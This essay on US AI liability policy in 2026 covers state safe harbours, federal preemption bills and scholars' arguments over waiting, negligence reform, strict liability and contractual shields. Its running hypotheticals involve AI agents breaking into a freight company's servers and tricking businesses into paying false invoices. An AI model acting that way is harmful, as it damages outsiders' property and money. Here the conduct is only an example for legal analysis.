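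The Illinois bill would thus remove liability for many of the disasters for which the ARCH Act would make it strict. It would also create a perverse incentive, because a merely careless developer could owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of property damage but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. By contrast, Price-Anderson required reactor operators to provide a fund for victims in return for limited liability.

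Other state safe harbours are milder. MultiState reports that some proposals would protect companies that follow recognised risk management practices, such as those in a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Texas already has a defence of this kind, but it applies to penalties that the attorney general seeks under the state's AI law and does not block ordinary tort claims.

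### Stopping the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The ban covered new rules on civil liability but exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable systems. Ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, but a state could not have enforced a statute like the ARCH Act. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override state law by itself.

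In June 2026, a bipartisan group led by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a House draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for a shorter period, three years, from creating or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. General tort law does not target AI development, so the freight company's negligence claim would probably survive. The ARCH Act would be vulnerable because it declares the development and training of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

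An automatic end after three years would make this bar easier to correct than a permanent one, but Congress could extend it. If each renewal had probability *s*, the bar would last an average of

3 / (1 − *s*)

years. That is six years if *s* is 50% and fifteen if *s* is 80%. For as long as it lasted, states could not try different liability rules for developers, and Congress would learn less about which rules work.

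Support for preemption weakened after the summer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the agent incidents in a September letter that urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June framework, would create federal oversight of advanced models and leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues report the same of the SAFE AI Act and of Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

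Other proposals still included preemption in the autumn. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described talks between senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They were considering requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and overriding state AI laws, but had published no text by mid-September. If only the government could enforce the design duty and the override covered tort claims, the freight company would lose its right to sue.

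Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill that would preempt some state AI laws (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of losses above $1 billion. Anthropic called the proposals sensible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that passing a weak law now could forestall a stronger one later. This concern is reasonable because preemption would also prevent the states from filling the gap.

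### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as Hashim and colleagues note, and can then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. This improves the prospects of proposals such as Trahan's and makes a federal shield or broad preemption of state law less likely. It also increases r from the earlier test, the chance that Congress can still pass a liability law after waiting.

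The increase may be small. The Senate filibuster remains, and Trump, who prefers existing law to new AI rules, can veto any bill that passes. Congress was slow even when members of both parties wanted to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Durbin, the lead sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, and Lummis, the lead sponsor of the RISE Act, did not seek re-election, so other senators will have to take up both proposals. Hawley remains in the Senate and could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act and his own bill on hacking by AI agents.

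## The arguments for holding back and for legislating now

Legislators who take up AI liability again in 2027 will get conflicting advice from legal scholars and policy researchers. Some advise against passing a new law yet, some would leave the changes to judges, and some want a statute in force before AI causes a disaster.

### Keeping the option open

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses an idea from finance to argue for holding back. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) treats unused regulatory power as a real option, so a new rule's immediate benefits have to exceed the value of keeping that option open. He thinks the pacing problem is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise, though many people see it as a reason to hurry.

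The argument depends on existing law being able to cope for now. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with court cases and the government's powers to protect consumers and recall products. But a recall or a fine would not pay for the freight company's servers. During the wait, the company would have to rely mainly on negligence law, so Rinehart's argument is weak when applied to liability if negligence claims usually fail.

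Rinehart, writing about AI bills in general, does not estimate how likely waiting is to produce useful evidence, or say whether a bill could still pass afterwards. He adds that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. If he is right, that is a reason to make developers report accidents now.

### Elevators and general law

Dickinson would be wary of special legislation even after a long wait, because legislators can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge that a good detailed rule requires. One of his examples is the elevator. By 1905 a treatise on elevator law had reached its second edition, yet the courts' main rule was the familiar duty of reasonable care. Legislatures added details, and many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. New York prohibited women from operating one before 7 a.m., and Minnesota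 required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Those rules look foolish now, but they were safety rules, and a statute that makes developers pay for the damage their agents do need not include similar rules. Dickinson's better objection to such a statute is that laws about one technology treat similar conduct differently. The freight company could recover without proving carelessness if an AI agent corrupted its servers, but would have to prove it if a badly written conventional program did the same damage. The difference may be justified, because a programmer decides what a conventional program does, whereas an agent's developer releases something that chooses its own methods.

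Dickinson concedes that opaque systems make any rule based on fault harder to apply. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to tell whether the code, the training data or some interaction between the parts caused the error. He lists several ways for courts to respond, including strict liability when AI physically injures users or bystanders.

Another option, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, is to compare the harm an AI system causes with the weighted average for people and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose people do 60% of the work and cause $10 of harm per job, while AI systems do the other 40% and cause $5. The average, weighted by share of the work, is $8, so a system that causes $7 of harm per job meets the standard. Once AI systems do 90% of the work, the average falls to $5.50 and the same system fails. The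 standard becomes stricter without anyone amending it, but courts would need reliable figures on harm, which nobody has for AI agents.

Dickinson accepts strict liability as a possibility, so he disagrees with supporters of a statute mainly about whether courts or legislatures should adopt it. Courts can avoid the lobbying that shapes legislation, but Florida's courts took 27 years to settle how far a car owner's liability extended. Dickinson applies the same reasoning to immunity, and treats Section 230 as an example of what goes wrong when lawmakers abandon general law.

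### Distrust of courts and states alike

Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, is also wary of new state statutes but has much less faith in tort law. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he argued that social norms about AI were still forming, and that judges without technical training might steer the technology in ways nobody intended. He thought state attorneys general might lack the expertise too. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending, most of them in the states, and he feared that small developers could not afford to keep up with the resulting laws. He wanted Congress to prevent fifty separate state regimes.

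This argument supports federal action more than it supports waiting. A federal liability law would rest on the same unsettled norms as a state law and would be harder to correct. If Congress only blocked the states from legislating, victims would still depend on the tort law that Frazier considers premature. Frazier acknowledged that without federal rules, rulings in suits like *Garcia* would probably decide how the country handles harm from AI.

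Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that officials' lack of expertise is a reason to use liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers. Weil also thought Frazier exaggerated the problem of conflicting state laws, because the elements of negligence differ little between states and strict liability prescribes no procedures that could differ.

That answers the complaint about compliance costs, but some uncertainty would remain. A developer that was strictly liable in Rhode Island but liable only for negligence in Massachusetts could sell the same product in both, but it would have to insure against two different risks. Weil also overstated the effect of the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was then considering. He said it would leave no accountability, but ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived.

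### Extending negligence in the courts

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, trusts judges more. He argues that specialised rules fit general-purpose models badly because one model can act as a speaker, a tool or an agent in almost any field. Product liability, for example, generally requires someone to have sold or distributed a product, so it may not apply if a developer loses control of an agent during internal use or lets thieves copy a model. The general duty to take reasonable care can cover both cases.

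Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would suppress benefits that developers don't collect. For example, releasing a model that finds software flaws might earn its developer $50 million and save hospitals and other outsiders $500 million, but also help criminals do $100 million of damage. Society would gain a net $450 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $50 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a court can count the benefits to outsiders when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

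Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law has gaps. If an AI agent tricked a freight company into paying a false invoice, the economic loss doctrine would usually bar a negligence claim. He imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking about the markets. Someone who loses money by acting on the parrot's remarks can't sue the trader, and current doctrine treats the developer of a fraudulent agent the same way. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

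In a recent precedent, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, on the basis that the bank knew or should have known of the risk. A developer has an even closer connection to its agent, because it made the agent. Ramakrishnan adds that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour.

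Under his other proposal, a victim who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance by breaking into a server, could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would matter most for medium-sized losses. A business that has lost $300,000 and has a 70% chance of winning has an expected award of $210,000. It would sue if the case cost $100,000, but not if expert witnesses and document review raised the cost to $250,000. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it had taken care.

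Both changes would help the freight company, but each state's courts would have to adopt them separately, and only when a suitable case came before them. Massachusetts courts took 30 years to follow *MacPherson*. A state legislature could enact the rule about malfunctions in a few sentences, and every later victim in the state could then rely on it.

Ramakrishnan doesn't think better tort law would be enough. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, he fears that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks or disclosing what they find. He therefore wants government or independent experts to check developers' work before accidents happen. Some economic models predict that the threat of lawsuits encourages investigation, but even if they are right, developers may keep the results secret.

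### Different rules for different harms

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), also expect existing law to handle many AI cases with small adjustments. A court often doesn't need to know how a model reached its decision, because it can ask whether the defendant behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective. They consider the choice between one rule and several a harder problem. Over the centuries tort law has moved from many separate rules towards a general standard of care, but for AI they recommend several rules, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute applying depending on the use and the kind of harm.

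Separate rules for each type of AI system would confine mistakes, since a legislature could correct the rule for self-driving cars without changing the rule for chatbots. But such rules require boundaries between types, and a general-purpose model can easily belong to more than one. The same model may answer a doctor's question and buy supplies for the hospital. A rule that depends on the harm, such as damage to a stranger's computers, would be easier to apply than one that depends on the type of AI system.

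### Strict liability before the first disaster

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil doubts that courts ask the right question in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects an equally narrow inquiry for AI. If OpenAI ran all the standard tests and a criminal then got around the safeguards to run a huge scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil would have courts treat developing the most advanced systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that developers pay for harm even when they have followed best practice.

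Courts could do this without a statute. Punitive damages for near misses would be harder for them to introduce. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil conceded that the necessary changes were a lot to ask of judges, who could not confine them to AI, and he considered legislation the more likely route. His post series on liability law for reducing existential risk only suggests that legislatures consider announcing liability in advance and requiring insurance, but his arguments about developers' expectations and bankruptcy support a firmer recommendation.

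Ramakrishnan's side replies that developers would withhold models like the one that finds software flaws. Weil answers that if AI's benefits exceed its harms, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harms. That argument holds only when the beneficiaries are customers, and in the example, outsiders receive most of the benefit and pay nothing.

Rhode Island's SB 358, a 2025 bill that Weil helped to design, avoids much of this problem. A developer would be liable to an injured outsider if its system did something that would be a tort if a person did it. The victim would also have to show that neither the user nor any business that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the tort requires a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had the one the court would infer from a person's similar behaviour, unless the developer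 rebutted the presumption.

The freight company could sue under this bill if the retailer had no reason to expect a break-in. The developer of the flaw-finding model would not be liable for crimes that users intended. Like Ramakrishnan's proposed duty, the bill borrows its standard from the law that applies to people, but it would make even a careful developer pay. Strict liability limited in this way is easier to defend than strict liability for every harm to which an advanced model contributes.

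Punitive damages for near misses can account for catastrophes only up to a certain size, which Weil calculates from the number of near misses per uninsurable catastrophe. If there are 1,000, the limit is 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, or $10 trillion if insurance is available up to $10 billion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release.

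He also accepts that tort law can do little about election interference, or about a company whose published research leads its rivals to release systems carelessly. Some developers might move to countries with weaker liability rules, though they could still face suits wherever their systems did harm.

### Paying only if the harm occurs

Weil and Arnold argue that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a liability rule. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments but did not adopt them as its own view. Suppose one legislator thinks an AI agent has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. The first expects $500,000 of harm and may think a $200,000 testing requirement is worthwhile, while the second expects $10,000 of harm and will think it a waste. Under a liability rule they don't have to settle the dispute, because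 the developer pays $10 million if the accident happens and nothing if it doesn't.

Weil and Arnold compare liability with a carbon tax. Governments can tax emissions because they can measure them, but nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it in advance, so developers have to pay after the harm occurs instead. They argue that an insurance requirement could not replace liability, because a developer that nobody can successfully sue has no losses to insure.

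The developer still has to decide how much to spend on safety, and it will spend too little if it shares the second legislator's optimism. Liability also costs developers money because they must defend themselves against groundless suits. Weil and Arnold think this problem is worst where injuries are common despite good care, as in medicine, and accept that there may be a case for limiting liability there. They expect fewer such suits over extreme accidents, which are rare and easy to recognise.

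Uncertainty about AI is therefore a good reason to prefer liability to detailed regulation. But it doesn't show that a legislature should act now, because negligence law already provides a form of liability that applies only after harm occurs. The case for a new statute has to rest on the victims whom negligence law fails to compensate.

### Contracts and a shield

Developers also have a reason to want legislation, because courts can expand liability without it. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, pointed out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) that American judges, juries and scholars built strict product liability largely without legislatures. He concluded that defending the status quo was the riskiest course for developers. He considered giving them a liability shield in exchange for oversight by a regulator or compliance with industry standards, but also sketched a more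 ambitious system based on contracts.

In Ball's system, AI programs acting for the developer and for its business customer would negotiate who pays if something goes wrong. The developer might offer generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would gain protection from tort claims. The parties could renegotiate whenever a new model changed the risk, faster than any legislature or court could respond.

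The freight company has no contract with anyone in this arrangement. Ball would let the contracts compensate third parties, but the retailer and the developer save money by keeping that compensation low. If their contract set aside $500,000 and the shield blocked every other claim, the freight company would bear $9.5 million of a $10 million loss. A reader commented on the essay that contracts between developers and customers do not settle what a negligent developer owes an injured stranger. Lawmakers could meet this objection by limiting the shield to claims between the contracting parties.

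Ball didn't intend the system to cover catastrophes. He doubts that liability does much to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. He thinks developers may eventually need collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

### Information and capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should start preparing now to regulate AI, because agencies need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, but should avoid heavy regulation in the short term. They think that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form the change will take, and that governments will have to oversee it.

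They would require developers to report safety tests and accidents to the government, publish their safety plans and, later, undergo audits. They would also protect employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Such measures can cost companies very little. Winter and Bullock describe the burden of one abandoned federal proposal as roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies. In the earlier test, reporting raises q, the chance that waiting will answer the legislature's question, and leaves little unrecoverable expense if the law is repealed.

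Winter and Bullock doubt that existing tort law gives developers the right incentives. They urge legislatures to start sensible tort reforms as soon as possible, though they don't say which ones. Bullock (2026) describes Weil's combination of strict liability, punitive damages and insurance as compatible with their strategy.

They are less clear about what should end the period of preparation. Bullock says he can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Without an agreed trigger, opponents of a bill can always ask for more evidence. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, and a legislature could write a liability statute that way. The event might be a certain number of reported break-ins by AI agents, or a finding that courts had dismissed most outsiders' claims for lack of proof.

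A legislature that waits for break-ins to reach a set monthly number before it starts drafting needs to set that number low. If break-ins double every six months and Congress takes 18 months to respond, there will be eight times as many a month when the law takes effect. A Congress unwilling to accept more than 80 a month would have to start drafting when there were ten. Passing the statute beforehand, with an automatic trigger, removes most of the delay but gives developers a reason to under-report. Strict liability for damage to strangers needs a trigger less than a licensing law does, because developers owe nothing until someone suffers damage.

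### How fast progress changes the value of waiting

Winter and Bullock report that at some leading developers, current AI systems write most of the code for the next ones. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A record of the accidents that AI agents caused in 2024 would have been a poor guide to what such a model could do.

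Fast progress can make waiting less valuable because harm grows during the delay and evidence may be out of date by the time a legislature uses it. The table uses the earlier example of a legislature choosing between passing a strict liability statute now and passing it later. It assumes that if agents prove dangerous, a delay leads to preventable harm of 5 in the first year. The longer the legislature waits, the more likely it is to get an answer that still applies. A positive figure means that waiting is better than acting now.

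| Length of wait | Chance of an answer that still applies | Gain from waiting if yearly harm stays at 5 | Gain from waiting if yearly harm doubles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One year | 20% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Two years | 35% | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Three years | 45% | 4.8 | −3.2 |

The legislature does best to wait three years if harm is steady and one year if it doubles every year. In the doubling case, waiting three years is worse than acting at once. If new capabilities make old evidence useless so quickly that the chance of an answer never rises above 20%, waiting one year is best whether harm is steady or doubling.

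AI progress can also help legislators learn. More businesses use agents each year, so incidents that once took a decade to accumulate may occur within months. Faster change makes a statute's future value harder to predict, which increases the value of waiting in the real-options model. These effects support a short delay during which someone collects evidence more than they support waiting years for appeals to be decided.

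Some lessons also stay useful longer than others. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A court's view of which tests were reasonable in 2026 may become outdated just as quickly. Evidence about whether victims can identify the developer, prove their case and collect damages should stay useful longer. With cars, the discovery that many drivers could not pay damages remained relevant after the early cases about frightened horses had ceased to be.

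Rapid progress in AI strengthens Dickinson's warning against detailed statutes but weakens his case for relying on courts, since negligence rulings depend on the precautions available at the time. It is less of a problem for Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule and the Rhode Island bill, because both depend mainly on what the agent did. Near-miss damages may work less well. If each model is much more capable than the last, there may be few near misses before a catastrophe, which would strengthen the case for insurance or approval before release.

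Frazier's wish for settled norms is the hardest to reconcile with fast progress. People may agree on how a careful developer behaves, then have to reconsider when the next generation of agents arrives. A legislature that waited for lasting agreement might never pass a law, and judges would keep deciding these cases under the tort law that Frazier distrusts.
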